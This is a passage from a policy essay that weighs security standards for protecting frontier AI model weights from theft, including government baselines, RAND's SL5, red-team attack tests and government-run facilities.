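Compliance is weaker evidence of protection against a skilled attacker, as the breaches and incomplete reviews of Microsoft's authorized services have shown. Karnofsky, writing from inside a developer, warns that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about whether their security standard had to stop technically skilled employees who were allowed to use the weights. Companies could have the same disagreement over Level 6, because its controls don't specify which attackers a system must withstand.

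Karnofsky's experience supports using a broad list like Level 6. He worries that Anthropic concentrated on model weights, and especially on limiting outgoing data, at the expense of many small improvements to ordinary security. A long government baseline is dull, but it makes a company examine every area of its security.

Having a skilled team try to steal the weights is a more direct way to test whether someone can. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly attacks on strategically important AI systems. The teams would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. They would also test what a rogue employee could do with a real login. The company would have to fix serious problems quickly.

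Such tests are better at revealing weakness than at proving strength. Suppose a team attacks four times in a year, with equal skill and independent methods, and fails each time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance that an attack succeeds could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

After 12 failed attacks in three years, the upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds is still 22%. A real operation could also spend years on one target, which a quarterly exercise can't imitate. But a company would learn more from one successful attack than from a long report documenting that it meets its controls.

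The fifth premise is plausible for criminals and less determined states, but nobody has shown that it holds for a state's top-priority operations. A company that adopts Level 6 without regular attack tests would have little idea how much protection it had gained.

### The rival starting points

Nevo would start from the ways people steal models. Using RAND's attack routes, which range from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, he proposes a program covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and testing. He takes this approach because he believes no existing facility or security plan can defend a leading AI system against the most capable states while also allowing full use of it.

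*AI Security Priorities* supports a narrower version of this approach, hardware built specifically to protect weights, and expects it to be useful in national security settings where existing confidential computing isn't enough. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters.

Starting from attack routes prioritizes the measures that matter most for protecting weights. A developer might require two approvals for copying a model before it buys a second generator. But RAND's SL5 benchmark limits companies to software they write themselves or get from an extremely reliable supplier, and the Apollo researcher warns that flaws in new internal tools are more likely to stay hidden because these tools have fewer users than popular public ones. RAND's benchmarks also include FedRAMP High, so this approach adds to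 a government baseline rather than replacing it.

NIST is starting its AI overlays from a moderate baseline, which suits ordinary business systems. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also recommends only level 2 security for advanced models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. The company accepts that states might want such models, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would probably not be worth its "costs to innovation."

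Nevo criticizes DeepMind for also planning only level 2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, since that level doesn't stop criminal syndicates or insiders. DeepMind's framework recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, provided the whole field adopts it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for the industry at that stage, but the company promises only ambitious research projects on security in its own plan.

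Anthropic's reason is that it fears falling behind its competitors. Nevo adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, which gives them too little reason to pay for security. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI accept the competitive argument but think it commits Anthropic to pushing harder for regulation than it has. The same pressures would affect Level 6 as a voluntary standard, because competitors could ignore it, however good it is.

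A company could also use attack tests as its only standard and let its engineers choose how to meet it. This avoids paperwork, but an NSA team would probably break into a company with weak security in the first week, and the company would then need a list of improvements anyway. Tests are more useful once the basic controls are in place.

Another possibility is to move the most important models into government facilities. Nevo wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small pilot sites first. These would run finished models, and could take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that its theft would be dangerous. Full-scale data centers would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. In 2024, Belfield proposed a larger version, in which the US and its allies would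 train the most advanced models together at heavily protected sites. He argued that this would be more secure and more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single country.

Government ownership would solve many of the problems with clearances and approved buildings, but it would take years, and the developer would still need to protect its models until the new sites opened. Level 6's list of requirements already exists. Adopting it might also make later regulation easier, since governments, Karnofsky expects, will more readily require practices that developers already follow than practices nobody has tried.

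### Who would be shut out?

Rules modeled on classified work could leave a few people in control of the strongest models and keep out the researchers most likely to find problems. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favors a partnership with the government but warns that government involvement carries its own risks.

These requirements could greatly restrict outsiders' access to models. If a developer applied Level 6's citizenship rule literally, the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute could not work on the systems that hold the developer's models. The SL5 draft has no such rule, but the network it describes has no outside connections, so an outside researcher who needed to study a model's internals would have to visit a secure site with an escort.

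Weak security can concentrate power too. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a hostile state that gets hold of a leading model and uses it for surveillance and military control. Access rules can also limit the people in charge. Anthropic's version 3.4 recommends that developers of the most capable models be able to restrict every employee, including the chief executive. Dual authorization would stop an executive from copying the weights without a second person's approval.

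A developer can keep its model weights secret and still share what it knows about the risks. Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers its Risk Reports with few or no redactions. But Williams and Freund note that the company decides what to redact and that its policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. Strict rules also need to cover only the strongest models, which leaves researchers free to study weaker and openly published ones, though those may not have the same dangerous abilities.

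The reply therefore depends on how much access outsiders actually get. The SL5 draft has no rule guaranteeing that access, and a developer could easily cite security to refuse an unwelcome inspection. A complete standard should specify who outside the company may test a protected model, and how.

### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends most on the claim that meeting the controls makes theft less likely and doesn't just produce paperwork. It also depends on the controls being affordable, because a company that finds its rules too expensive will probably weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

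The argument for starting from Level 6 could hold even if its claim about attackers is wrong. Level 6 is designed for a weaker threat than SL5, but a developer can add protections against the stronger one. The controls also don't all have to suit model weights, as long as enough of them do.

A company's inability to meet some of the controls is also tolerable by itself, but it is more serious against a stronger attacker. To get from Secret-level protection to SL5, a developer needs better vetting, encryption and buildings rather than a longer list of controls, and these are the areas where it most needs the government's help.

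A developer that wants to stop criminals and ordinary state operations has good enough reason to use the control list behind Level 6, preferably through CNSSI 1253 with an H-H-L rating. It should start with dual authorization, limits on outgoing data and regular attack tests rather than work through the list in order. Of these three, Level 6 requires only the tests.
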